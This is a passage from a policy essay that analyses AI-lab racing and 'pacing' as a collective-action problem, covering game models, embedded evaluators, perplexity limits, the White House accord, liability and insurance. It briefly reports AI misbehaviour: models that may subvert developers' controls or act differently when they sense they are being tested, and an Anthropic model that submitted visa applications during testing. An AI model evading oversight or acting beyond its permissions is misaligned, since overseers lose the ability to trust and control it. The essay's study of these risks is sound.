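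The middle range is a precise version of the case Olson called indeterminate. The same two firms, with the same costs, can race or pace depending on what each expects of the other. Above the upper cutoff, the group begins to resemble a privileged group, because a leader will slow down temporarily in its own interest. Below the lower cutoff, the firms will not pace unless something changes their payoffs.

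Fiercer rivalry widens the middle range. If a rival's progress reduced a firm's annual growth by 19 percentage points instead of 10, the firms would gain almost nothing by racing together. The lower cutoff would fall from 5 percent to half a percent, and the upper cutoff would stay at 10 percent. Restraint would be worth more to both firms, but they could still get stuck in a race.

Threats can help in this range. Fudenberg and Koh show that a threat by each firm to race forever after any departure from pacing is credible and sustains pacing whenever pacing is at least as profitable as racing. The threat doesn't sustain pacing when the danger is low. The most profitable arrangement also isn't always the safest. For some parameter values, both firms earn more by taking turns at risky development, each letting the other run ahead for a while, than by pacing.

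Nobody knows which row of the table describes the real companies, and the companies may disagree about which one does. A company that believes the hazard is 3 percent will race even if its rival believes it is 9 percent. The disaster could be physical, but for a profit-maximising firm, a public backlash that permanently shut down the business would also count.

### Why faster safety research may not end the race

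Faster progress on safety favours pacing in this model, but it need not make racing unstable. With a higher g, firms give up less growth by keeping to the safe speed, so both cutoffs fall. A racing firm also pulls away from the threshold more slowly, so racing becomes less dangerous.

When the hazard rises in proportion to the distance above the threshold, the two effects shrink together. In the example, in its original units of time, racing stops being an equilibrium once each unit of distance adds more than about 7.5 to the hazard. That figure falls towards 4 as the speed of safety approaches the firms' full speed. If each unit adds less than 4, racing remains an equilibrium however fast safety advances, as long as it is slower than the firms' full speed.

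This result depends on how the risk grows once the frontier passes the threshold. Suppose instead that the hazard jumps to 3 percent a year as soon as the frontier passes the threshold and stays there. Racing would then be just as dangerous if the frontier drifted away from safety more slowly, and in the example racing would stop being an equilibrium once safety moved at more than 85 percent of full speed. So the value of safety research to a group like this depends partly on whether a small overshoot is already dangerous.

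### Why hidden capabilities make pacing harder

In the basic model, each firm can see exactly how capable the other is, but real companies use new AI models internally before releasing them. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a fixed lag between developing a capability and deploying it. During that lag, the rival can't see the capability, and the capability brings no profit or danger.

A firm that speeds up in secret builds a lead of (1 − g) times the lag before its rival notices. The rival can then race too, but it can't undo the lead, which raises the cheating firm's profits until a disaster occurs. In the middle range, pacing therefore lasts only if the lag is short enough.

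The longest lag the firms can tolerate depends on how much better pacing is for them than racing. With the ten-year unit of time and a constant hazard above the threshold, their formula gives a limit of about six years at a hazard of 9 percent, two years at 7 percent and less than eleven months at 6 percent. A shorter unit of time would shrink these figures, but the pattern would remain. Secrecy does the most damage when the firms barely prefer pacing. Below the lower cutoff, openness makes no difference, because the firms would race anyway.

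Fudenberg and Koh conclude that firms can benefit from committing to reveal their internal progress, and mention outside evaluators working inside the companies as one way to do this. A company normally has commercial reasons to keep such information from its rivals. In the middle range, it may also have a reason to share it, because rivals that can see what it is doing have less cause for suspicion.

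### What a model of two firms leaves out

When there are only two firms, each knows whom to watch and punish, but in a group of five, any one company can end the arrangement. If the companies have threatened to race forever after a single departure, carrying out that threat would also punish the four that kept to the arrangement. Each company also has to judge the intentions of four rivals. If it gave each of them an independent 80 percent chance of holding back, the chance that all four would do so would be only 41 percent. Newcomers and Chinese developers add to the number of rivals, and they may not have promised to hold back.

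The model also takes safety progress as given, so neither firm can pay for more of it. Pacing gives the firms more time, which is useful because the threshold keeps moving at the same speed. Amodei argues that extra time has become more useful. In his view, a slowdown made little sense in 2023 because researchers could learn little about dangerous behaviour from the weak models of that time. He thinks they can learn much more from current models, and that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

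Two other assumptions probably make restraint look easier than it is. The first is that both firms know exactly where the safety threshold lies, but Anthropic has said that it often could not tell from its own tests whether a model was dangerous. The second is that the firms have a fixed top speed, but AI models increasingly help build their successors, so a secret head start could grow instead of staying constant.

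Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about profit, but they note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about the harm to society. Some of the people who run the frontier companies say they care about that harm.

### The endorsements of September 2026

Employees of the frontier companies had already described their situation as a collective action problem in July 2026. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement with 1,171 signatures in one early version, noted that each company is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". The signers included Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and senior staff at Google DeepMind. Fudenberg and Koh report that the statement had 1,386 signatures by September.

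The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing automated AI research. It didn't ask the companies to slow down. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, said he signed because he thought the statement would help establish common knowledge that coordination might be necessary, and he hoped the companies would start designing the mechanisms voluntarily. His reason fits the theory well, because in the middle range of the model a company's beliefs about its rivals matter as much as its own wishes.

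On September 12 Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed three steps. Each frontier company would let outside evaluators work inside it. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress. Democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones. Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. Anthropic committed to letting evaluators in without waiting for anyone else, but he said some of the coordination between companies would need government support for legal reasons.

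The heads of three other companies responded the same day. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk of SpaceXAI wrote "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at half past twelve that "we need to pace the frontier". At seven in the evening, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but said the details needed working through. Within nine hours, the heads of four rival companies had endorsed slower development. Meta's was not among them, although the company's chief AI scientist had signed the July statement.

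That night David Sacks, a former official in the Trump administration, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace the frontier without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to have rules written in their own favour. His motives may have been hostile, but the test was fair. A company that intends to race can gain by praising pacing, because its rivals may believe it and slow down. An endorsement is therefore weak evidence that a company will slow down until it does something that loses it money or time.

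Altman accepted part of the challenge. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), he said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's offer on evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He had also said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because it had too much safety work to do.

Both companies have since reported slowing down. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wrote in a November essay that OpenAI had paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". Anthropic announced its six-week delay in pretraining on the day the essay appeared. These are the kind of sacrifices Sacks asked for. But in the companies' accounts, neither pause was part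 of a bargain in which one company would slow down only if the other did. The pauses are better evidence that the leading companies will accept short delays than that one company's restraint produces another's.

Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI are harder to classify. Hassabis and Musk endorsed a general direction that day, but in the remarks Berkowitz quotes, neither man named a step his company would take.

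### Whether rivals can see restraint

The most practical objection to mutual restraint is that rivals can't see much of it. For example, they can't see whether a company has stopped training its next model. If OpenAI's rivals learned of its September pause only from the November essay, they couldn't have responded while it lasted.

Tests of finished models don't solve this. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that such tests could not have caught the attack on Hugging Face, which arose much earlier in development. It gives several reasons to look inside the companies. Some of the worst risks come from models that a company uses internally before release. Many risks depend on a company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. And a model that can tell it is being tested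 may behave differently.

Embedded evaluators, who work inside a company with access similar to its employees', are meant to fill this gap. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who sometimes work inside banks and called them the key to verifying any promise about pacing.

On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit evaluator. METR will publish its risk assessments. The step also followed from a White House accord Anthropic had signed. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in a company they assess. It also works with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture. Six METR employees received company equipment and desks, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), but Anthropic can require them to redact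 certain sensitive findings.

OpenAI followed on November 16, naming Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as its first assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Six people from Apollo will spend four months at the company, according to Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' controls, whether models do so in tests or in internal use, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the later stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Transluce will review the company's own alignment tests during a six-week stay, according to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Goodfire will study the models' internal workings, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

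These terms are narrower than Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) contrasts the "employee level" access he offered with a pilot that appears much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors and noted that nobody had forced OpenAI to do this. But he concluded that the pilot did not meet the September pledge and worried that the company was retreating from it. OpenAI had presented the pilot as fulfilling the weaker White House accord and had not mentioned the pledge.

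The rules on publication matter just as much. OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo Research can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo Research can establish it independently. However, it may tell the public about these limits and how they affected its conclusions, so a rival can learn that information is missing even if it can't learn what that information is.

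Whether OpenAI has kept its promise is thus open to interpretation. Askell and colleagues had warned that when an agreement is unclear, there may be no clear line between keeping it and breaking it, so the other side doesn't know when to respond. Anthropic could regard the pilot as a first instalment or as a sign that OpenAI will do less than it says, and each reading would justify a different response.

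The evaluators' work also doesn't fully cover what mutual restraint requires. The organisations describe the OpenAI assignments as checking whether its models are well behaved and whether its safeguards work. A rival in a pacing agreement would mainly want to know how fast OpenAI is advancing. In September, Anthropic came closer to providing this information with *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which reports how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well it oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Anthropic planned to let outside evaluators monitor such figures.

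METR now works with both companies, so in principle it could confirm to each that the other was keeping to an agreed pace without revealing trade secrets. But a public report that arrives months after the fact creates its own delay. Apollo Research also cautions in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that embedded evaluations "may not amount to much" if evaluators lack access or resources, or if companies ignore their findings when making decisions.

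### Limits based on perplexity

Even with perfect access, evaluators would need something to measure. On November 22, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text. A lower perplexity means better predictions, and a perplexity of 2 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments. Researchers usually report the logarithm of perplexity, called the loss, and measure it after pretraining.

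Pachocki also published OpenAI's record of the measure. According to The Rupture Brief, the company has tracked it since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 has used internal code kept out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models had begun to solve open mathematical problems by the time it reached about 0.76. If these are natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. The change looks small for such a large difference in ability, so a useful limit would have to be precise.

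Under the proposal, companies would adopt common limits and cross each one only after their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a specific milestone. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Urges Industry Limits on AI Development* (2026) notes that the limits would rest only partly on perplexity. On November 30, Altman and Brockman argued more broadly in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The proposal is close to pacing as Fudenberg and Koh define it, in which a company advances to a threshold, waits there, and advances again only after safety has progressed.

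Pachocki acknowledged that publishing the figures would give competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought that the urgency of shared safety measures outweighed this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thanked the company for publishing them anyway and called perplexity a good candidate for one such measure. He also quoted a METR employee who thought perplexity much better than counting computing power alone, because companies keep finding ways to get more capability from the same amount of computing power.

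Anthropic replied within two weeks with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve "in kind" and wrote that he was eager to collaborate on shared measures. He and Pachocki had both signed the employees' statement in July. Their exchange is perhaps the clearest case so far of one company answering another's sacrifice with a similar one.

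However, Kaplan doubted that loss could be the basis for a limit, because it misses much of what makes a model capable. Loss measures a model before reinforcement learning, which teaches it to write code and solve scientific problems. In an example that The Rupture Brief takes from Kaplan's figures, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, have almost the same loss, about 0.904, but score 127 and 142.5 on an index of capability. A company could therefore keep to a limit on loss and still make its models much more capable.

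Kaplan's larger worry was that if a limit held back pretraining, companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thought might be the more dangerous path. Cartels have a similar problem when they fix a price and their members start to compete on advertising or service instead. An agreement that limits only one way of competing pushes companies toward the others, which in AI may be more dangerous.

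He also considered the measure easy to game. The two companies' figures are not comparable either, because each company uses its own private code. A loss of 0.8 at OpenAI and 0.8 at Anthropic may describe models of different ability. The companies could make the figures comparable by letting an outside evaluator hold a common test text, but reinforcement learning would still need a separate measure of what finished models can do.

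The Rupture Brief points out that the two OpenAI essays mention no outside checks, while Kaplan's proposal includes evaluators embedded in the companies. The disagreement is partly about technique, but it also affects how much trust an agreement would require. If each company scored itself on text that nobody else could see, its rivals would have to believe the score, so the limit would do little to reassure a company already suspicious of the others.

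## The view that outside compulsion is needed

Even if outsiders could measure a limit on AI capabilities perfectly, a company could still break it. People who favour outside compulsion worry that companies may cheat on one another even when all would gain from restraint. Separately, they worry that even companies that never cheated would look after their own interests, while most of the harm from a disaster would fall on other people.

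Olson treated coercion as one kind of selective incentive, but separating the two helps when judging actual proposals. Here, coercion means an order that a company can't lawfully refuse, such as a ban on training a model. A selective incentive leaves the company a choice but makes one option more expensive, as a higher insurance premium does.

### Promises without penalties

In the earlier game between two companies, if the reward for cutting corners against a careful rival is 12, a company gets 2 more by cutting corners than by being careful, whatever its rival does. Both companies then cut corners and get 4 each, when they could have had 10 each. Each would still gain by breaking a promise to be careful, because the promise doesn't change the payoffs.

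If the expected penalty for cutting corners is more than 2, a company does better to be careful whatever its rival does. If a regulator catches only half of all violations, the fine has to be more than 4. When the fine is high enough, both companies are careful, so neither pays it, and each is 6 better off than without the law.

A company can therefore sincerely want a law that restricts it. Olson found the same attitude in labour unions, where over 90 percent of members stayed away from meetings but over 90 percent would vote to make membership compulsory. He considered this consistent, because a worker gains from paying dues if everyone else has to pay them too. Amodei made a similar case for legislation in November. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) quotes him as writing that even if Anthropic and most of its rivals were completely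 safe, "all it takes is the defection of one company" to endanger the public.

This argument is weaker if companies can punish one another. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the threat of a renewed race can sometimes sustain pacing without any law. A law would still make it easier for each company to expect restraint from the others.

### Harm outside the group

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance of a disaster that would cost the five companies 100 in total and everyone else 10,000. A safety measure costing 30 would remove the risk. The measure is worth 10 to the companies and 1,010 to everyone, including the companies.

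The companies would lose 20 by paying for the measure. Even if they trusted one another completely and split every cost fairly, they would unanimously reject it, although it is worth more than thirty times its price. Better cooperation doesn't help, because the companies are already doing what is best for them as a group.

Company 1 still fails Olson's condition if the public counts as part of the group. Its 40 percent of the companies' gain is 4 out of a total of 1,010, or about 0.4 percent, and it would need about 3 percent to pay for the measure alone. The public receives 99 percent of the gain, but it is a latent group, in which no one person has a reason to pay. A government can act for such a group by forcing the companies to buy the measure or by taxing everyone to pay for it.

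Alex Pascal, who directs the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society, said that a race was driving AI companies to make unsafe decisions and that the American people bore the consequences (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

The gap would be smaller if the people running the companies cared about outsiders. If they gave harm to others 2 percent of the weight they gave their own losses, the measure would be worth 30 to them, enough to cover its cost. If it cost 500, the weight would have to be 49 percent. Modest concern for the public may therefore be enough to justify safety tests and misuse filters, but probably not a long pause, especially in a company whose shareholders don't share that concern.

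### The White House accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a two-page agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI). Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, calls it the "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The signers were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Elon Musk for xAI and Jensen Huang for the chip maker Nvidia. All five frontier companies in Epoch AI's estimates were represented, but no Chinese company was.

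*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four steps. Each company should monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and make sure the models don't hack into other systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and so should an independent external auditor or evaluator. Finally, an independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and make sure the company fixes any problems. None of these steps limits how fast a company may advance.

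The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies had to police themselves. He added that "we automatically have regulation" through the Justice Department and the FBI (Kinnard, 2026, *'We can't stifle it'*). But those agencies mainly pursue crimes, and failing to hire a safety auditor isn't normally a crime. Rugaber and colleagues also point out that the companies were already taking some of these measures or had promised to, so signing required little change.

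A company could also keep its promise without achieving much. Desai (2026) notes in *Schellman CEO* that the accord doesn't define who may carry out an audit, what makes an auditor independent or how to handle conflicts of interest. One company could comply by hiring a demanding auditor with wide access, and another by asking the firm that helped design its controls to examine only a few of them. Desai's firm sells such audits, so she has an interest in stricter standards, but the accord does leave these points undefined.

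The government followed up in October, when its new AI task force told companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*. An Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing, according to a State Department spokesman. The task force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until mid-February 2027, to work out how the government should handle AI. It also asked the president's science advisers for a report on AI risks, Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*.

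On December 3 the White House published deadlines. By December 31, each company is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum standards for those controls and aim to hold a board committee meeting. However, the pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

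The accord is currently neither coercion nor a selective incentive in any formal sense. Its deadlines make it easier to see which companies have kept their promises, and Olson accepted that this kind of publicity could help. A company that missed a deadline might lose favour with the White House or face a claim that it had misled its customers. But nobody has fixed these consequences in advance, so a company can't be sure they would follow.

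### Amodei's five principles for legislation

Amodei's November essay proposes replacing promises with legal duties. His first principle is that a company should have to assess the risks each time it starts training a new frontier model or using one internally. It would also have to disclose serious incidents and share sensitive details with independent evaluators or regulators. These duties would cover models the public never sees, which matters because rivals and customers can't pressure a company over a model they don't know about.

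Under the second principle, government agencies or testers they license would examine frontier models for dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The government could block a release, or even training and internal use, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. Amodei wants a defined administrative process for these decisions so that they aren't arbitrary or secret.

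The third principle would require every frontier company to give embedded evaluators roughly the same access as its employees. Karpf had objected to a voluntary version in September. He argued that supervisors work inside banks only because the government requires it and can impose huge fines. He also expected that evaluators who earned far less than the people they were checking would eventually apply for jobs at the company. A legal duty would solve the first problem, but not the second unless the law also changed who pays the evaluators and how much.

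The fourth principle is a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, such as a longer, legally required version of the waiting period Anthropic has adopted.

The fifth is a limit on how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry. In September Amodei considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research or blocking models that reach a capability threshold without adequate safeguards. According to Parekh, Amodei now prefers thresholds enforced by a qualified agency, because they reward companies for making models safer. A limit on computing power would slow a careful company as much as a careless one.

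Parekh observes that the powers to test models and to pace the industry together come close to a licence to train. These powers are coercive in the plain sense, since a company could not buy its way out. The thresholds also give companies a selective incentive, because a company that improved its safeguards sooner could move ahead sooner. The duties to assess risks, admit evaluators and wait before using a new model would be coercive only if the law attached serious penalties to them.

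These powers would address both worries. A company could slow down knowing that its rivals had to do the same, and an agency could require a measure that all five companies considered too expensive. But the agency would need to judge the danger better than the companies do, and Anthropic's own tests have often been inconclusive. Critics also suspect that such rules would protect the companies already at the frontier.

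### Liability for outside harm

Liability instead leaves companies to decide what to do but makes them pay for the damage. In the example with outside harm of 10,000, suppose the companies had to pay for part of that harm and split the bill in proportion to their shares of the group's gain. The table shows what the measure costing 30 would then be worth to them.

| Outside harm the companies pay for | Gain to all five | Gain to Company 1 | Who would pay for the measure |
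|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 | Nobody |
| 500 | 60 | 24 | Several companies, if they cooperate |
| 1,000 | 110 | 44 | Company 1, alone if necessary |
| 10,000 | 1,010 | 404 | Any of the five, alone if necessary |

The measure becomes worthwhile for the group once the companies have to pay for more than 200 of the outside harm, and for Company 1 to take alone once they have to pay for more than 650. So the law can affect which kind of group the companies form. Making them pay for even 7 percent of the outside harm would turn a group with no reason to act into a privileged one.

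Companies already face some liability. OpenAI is defending a class-action lawsuit over the attack on Hugging Face, and Anthropic warned investors about "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. Amodei wants legislation to leave this liability in place, so that a company could be sued even if it had followed the new rules. Mowshowitz agrees, and both think liability isn't enough by itself.

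One reason is that courts can't collect money that a company doesn't have. Lawyers call a company that can't pay the damages it owes judgment-proof. If the five companies were worth 700 in total and the disaster itself cost them 100, victims could recover at most 600. The measure would then be worth 28 to Company 1, slightly less than it costs, and 9,400 of the outside harm would go uncompensated.

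### Mandatory insurance

Insurance can reduce this problem because a company pays its premium before anything goes wrong. An insurer covering 5,000 of the outside harm would have to charge at least 500 if the risk were 10 percent. If it dropped that charge for companies that adopted the measure, each would spend 30 to save 500. The insurer would need enough capital or reinsurance to pay the claim, but the companies would not need to be worth 5,000.

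*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines whether insurers could make frontier AI safer. Insurance can create moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else will pay for their mistakes. It reduces harm only if the insurer does enough to offset this, for example by inspecting companies, refusing to cover reckless ones, paying for safety research or leaving companies to bear part of each loss. Insurers in other industries have sometimes done these things, but they have also sometimes charged too little in order to win customers, or encouraged superficial compliance.

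Trout proposes requiring a few major AI developers to carry insurance, but only for catastrophes that ordinary policies usually exclude. He favours a single specialised insurer, ideally a mutual, which is owned by the companies it covers. The mandate would bar pure captives, which are insurers that a company sets up to insure only itself, because they wouldn't spread the risk to anyone else. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though it did not fund the research.

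A mutual would make liability partly collective, because a disaster at one company would drain a fund that all of them had paid into. Trout also cites Benjamin Gil Friedman's proposal for "shared residual liability" among frontier companies. The Price-Anderson Act applies a version of this idea to the American nuclear industry. If a reactor accident exhausts the operator's own insurance, all the operators have to contribute to the remaining cost, up to a limit.

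Sharing the cost gives each company a reason to watch the others, but it can also bring back free riding. Suppose five companies pay equal premiums, and one spends 30 on a measure that cuts the mutual's expected claims by 100. Its own premium falls by only 20, so it loses 10 while the other four save 80 between them. If the mutual based each company's premium on that company's own risk, its premium would fall by the full 100. Requiring companies to buy insurance is coercion, but the premium is a selective incentive only if it depends on what each company does.

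Such premiums would be hard to set because there have been no AI catastrophes to learn from. Trout finds that insurance works best when a company, or its insurer, has to pay whether or not the company was careless, but Amodei wants companies to be liable when they fail to take reasonable care. Under Amodei's rule, a company that took reasonable care could cause a catastrophe and owe nothing, so an insurer would have less reason to push it beyond the usual standard of care.

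### What the EU AI Act can already enforce

The European Union already has some of the powers that Amodei wants American regulators to have. Its AI Act, passed in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

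Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and order a developer to reduce a serious risk. It can also restrict a model's sale in the EU or have it withdrawn. Fines can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher.

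The Act is a form of coercion, although a fine works more like a selective incentive if a company would rather pay it than comply. If Anthropic earned revenue at its October rate for a year, the maximum fine would be about $2.4 billion. Its annual revenue rate had grown by more than six times that amount in the previous three months, so a company that could gain a few months on its rivals might consider such a fine worth paying, but losing access to the European market would be harder to accept.

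But the Commission has no general power to set the pace of AI development. The Act mostly does not cover research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, so it is much weaker in that respect than Amodei's proposal to let a government block a training run.

### Acting before there is a law

Altman replies that companies don't need to wait for legislation. On the day of the White House accord, he said that OpenAI was pacing its progress, "which includes sometimes not training a model", according to Rugaber and colleagues. The day before, OpenAI had stopped the rollout of a new model over safety concerns. Parekh notes that Altman's November essay with Brockman gives the government no role in enforcing the limits the essay proposes.

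Altman is right that waiting would be a mistake. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027 and have promised to work on AI legislation. But Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton he expected the Trump administration to veto any regulation. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each house. States can act sooner, and California already has a frontier AI law, but no state can set the pace for the country as easily as Congress could.

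Acting early doesn't make a law unnecessary. Anthropic has delayed its training while asking for legislation that would bind everyone. OpenAI's pauses are evidence that companies will sometimes slow down without compulsion, which weakens the worry about cheating. They do less to ease the worry about harm to people outside the companies, because a company that chooses its own pauses also decides when they have become too much of a burden.

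### Rivals in other countries

Another objection is that national laws don't bind foreign rivals. If the United States slowed its companies down, Chinese developers could catch up and might be less careful. Trump called AI a race with China in which there is no second place. The two countries agreed in September to set up a channel for handling AI incidents, but Trump said he hadn't wanted to do more because America was ahead.

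The objection is stronger against some laws than others. In the example with outside harm, the measure costing 30 is worth buying if it lowers the chance of disaster by at least 0.3 percentage points. If half the original risk came from foreign companies that the law couldn't reach, the measure would still remove 5 points and be worth 505. A requirement to test models or secure them against theft could easily be worth its cost. A long pause costs much more and could increase the danger if it allowed a careless rival to take the lead.

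Amodei's answer is to slow China down as well. He would block exports of chips and chip-making equipment, stop Chinese companies from renting data centres abroad, and protect American models from theft and distillation, in which a developer trains a model on another model's outputs. Mowshowitz agrees that the American lead is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

These measures would give American companies more time, but they wouldn't make Chinese developers more careful. A law that controls access to a large market can do a little more. The EU AI Act, for example, applies to foreign companies that offer their models in Europe. But such a law has much less control over developers that stay out of the market, or over copies of open-weight models that people have already downloaded. Those developers' own governments would have to regulate them, and governments can free ride on one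 another too.

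## What kind of collective good AI safety is

People who hold these three views often have different safety measures in mind. The case for one company paying alone is strongest for published research and safety tests, which rivals can use at no loss to the company that paid for them. The case for mutual restraint is mostly about the pace of development, where a company that refuses to slow down can win customers from those that slow down. The case for compulsion relies heavily on dangers that the least careful company can create for everyone.

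Olson sorted collective goods by whether one member's gain is another's loss. The economist Jack Hirshleifer later sorted them by how members' contributions combine. Both distinctions matter for AI, and they don't always lead to the same conclusion.

### Inclusive and exclusive goods

Olson noticed that businesses in a market and lobbying groups both try to provide collective goods, but differ in whether they want their group to grow. A firm wants its competitors to leave the market, and would ideally have it to itself. An association that lobbies for lower taxes almost always wants more members, because they share the cost without reducing anyone's benefit.

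Olson traced the difference to the goods themselves. When firms hold back output to raise a price, customers will buy only so much at the higher price, so whatever one firm sells, the others can't. He called the higher price an exclusive collective good. A tax cut is an inclusive collective good, because its total benefit grows with the group. A good can still be inclusive if each new member slightly reduces what the others get, because they will welcome anyone whose dues make up for the loss.

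*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues) uses a more common classification than Olson's, based on whether people can be kept from using a good and whether one person's use leaves less for others. A stable climate is a public good, because nobody can keep others from enjoying it and nobody uses it up. Ocean fish are a common good, because anyone can catch them but each catch leaves fewer for other boats. A satellite network is a club good, because its owner can turn people away even though one more user would leave no less for the others. Olson's exclusive good resembles a common good, and his inclusive good is close to a public good.

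The same companies can be an exclusive group for one purpose and an inclusive group for another. Olson's example was an industry whose firms want few competitors when they restrict output but as many allies as possible when they lobby for a tariff. He saw a similar ambivalence in labour unions, which call for solidarity among all workers but sometimes use apprenticeship rules to keep some of them out of a trade.

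### Why a holdout has so much power

An inclusive group can usually manage without some of its members, but an exclusive group usually needs every firm that remains in the market to take part, because a single holdout can take the whole benefit.

Suppose five equal firms each sell 20 units at a price of 10, and each unit costs 8 to make. Each firm earns 40. If they cut their combined sales from 100 units to 80, the price rises to 12 and each earns 64, so together they gain 120.

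If one firm stays out of the agreement, it can sell as much as it likes at 12, while the other four have to keep cutting their own sales to hold the price there. Once the holdout sells 40 units, each of the others sells 10 and earns 40, the same as before the agreement. The holdout earns 160, so it has captured the entire gain of 120. If it sells more than that, the other four are worse off than before the agreement.

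Before anyone signs, the holdout could use this power to demand 100 of the 120 in return for joining, and the other four would still gain 5 each by accepting. But each of the five firms can make the same demand, and their demands would total 500. Olson compared this to a constitution that requires every vote to be unanimous. He expected members of exclusive groups to bargain more and reach agreement less often. In an inclusive group, a member that threatens to stay out has less leverage, because the others can go ahead and enjoy the good without it.

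Olson allowed for an exception when a holdout's costs rise steeply as it expands, because it then can't take over the whole market and the others may be able to put up with it. This could apply to AI, because a company needs chips and electricity to serve more customers. A holdout already short of computing power would pick up only part of the business its rivals gave up, at least until it built more data centres.

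### How research and pacing fit the distinction

Safety research is close to an inclusive good. If Anthropic publishes a way to detect deception in AI models, OpenAI can use it without leaving any less for Google DeepMind. A company that uses the method and publishes nothing in return is free riding, but it still helps the others, because a safer model at one company makes a disaster less likely for all.

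Blomquist and colleagues point out that work on safety and work on capabilities are often entangled. For example, training models on human feedback grew partly out of safety research and also made chatbots much more useful. A company that publishes such a method improves its rivals' products and loses some of its lead. It may then prefer to keep the method to itself, or to share it only with companies that share something back, which turns the research into a club good. Companies can also have honest reasons for secrecy, since a test is less useful once its questions are in a model's training data.

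Pacing looks more like a cartel. Companies that slow down give up sales, and one that doesn't can pick them up. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that some legal experts think a coordinated pause across the industry could be an "output restriction" that violates the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law. According to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (2026), a lawsuit soon followed, claiming that the four companies coordinated to slow AI development, potentially harming their paying subscribers.

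The members of a cartel want a higher price at their customers' expense, whereas companies that pace AI development are trying to lower the risk of a disaster. When one company benefits from that lower risk, the others benefit no less, and their customers benefit too. In this respect pacing is like an inclusive good, although companies that pace can lose business to a holdout, as they would in a cartel. Whether they need every company to take part depends on how much safety is left when one refuses.

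### Three ways contributions combine

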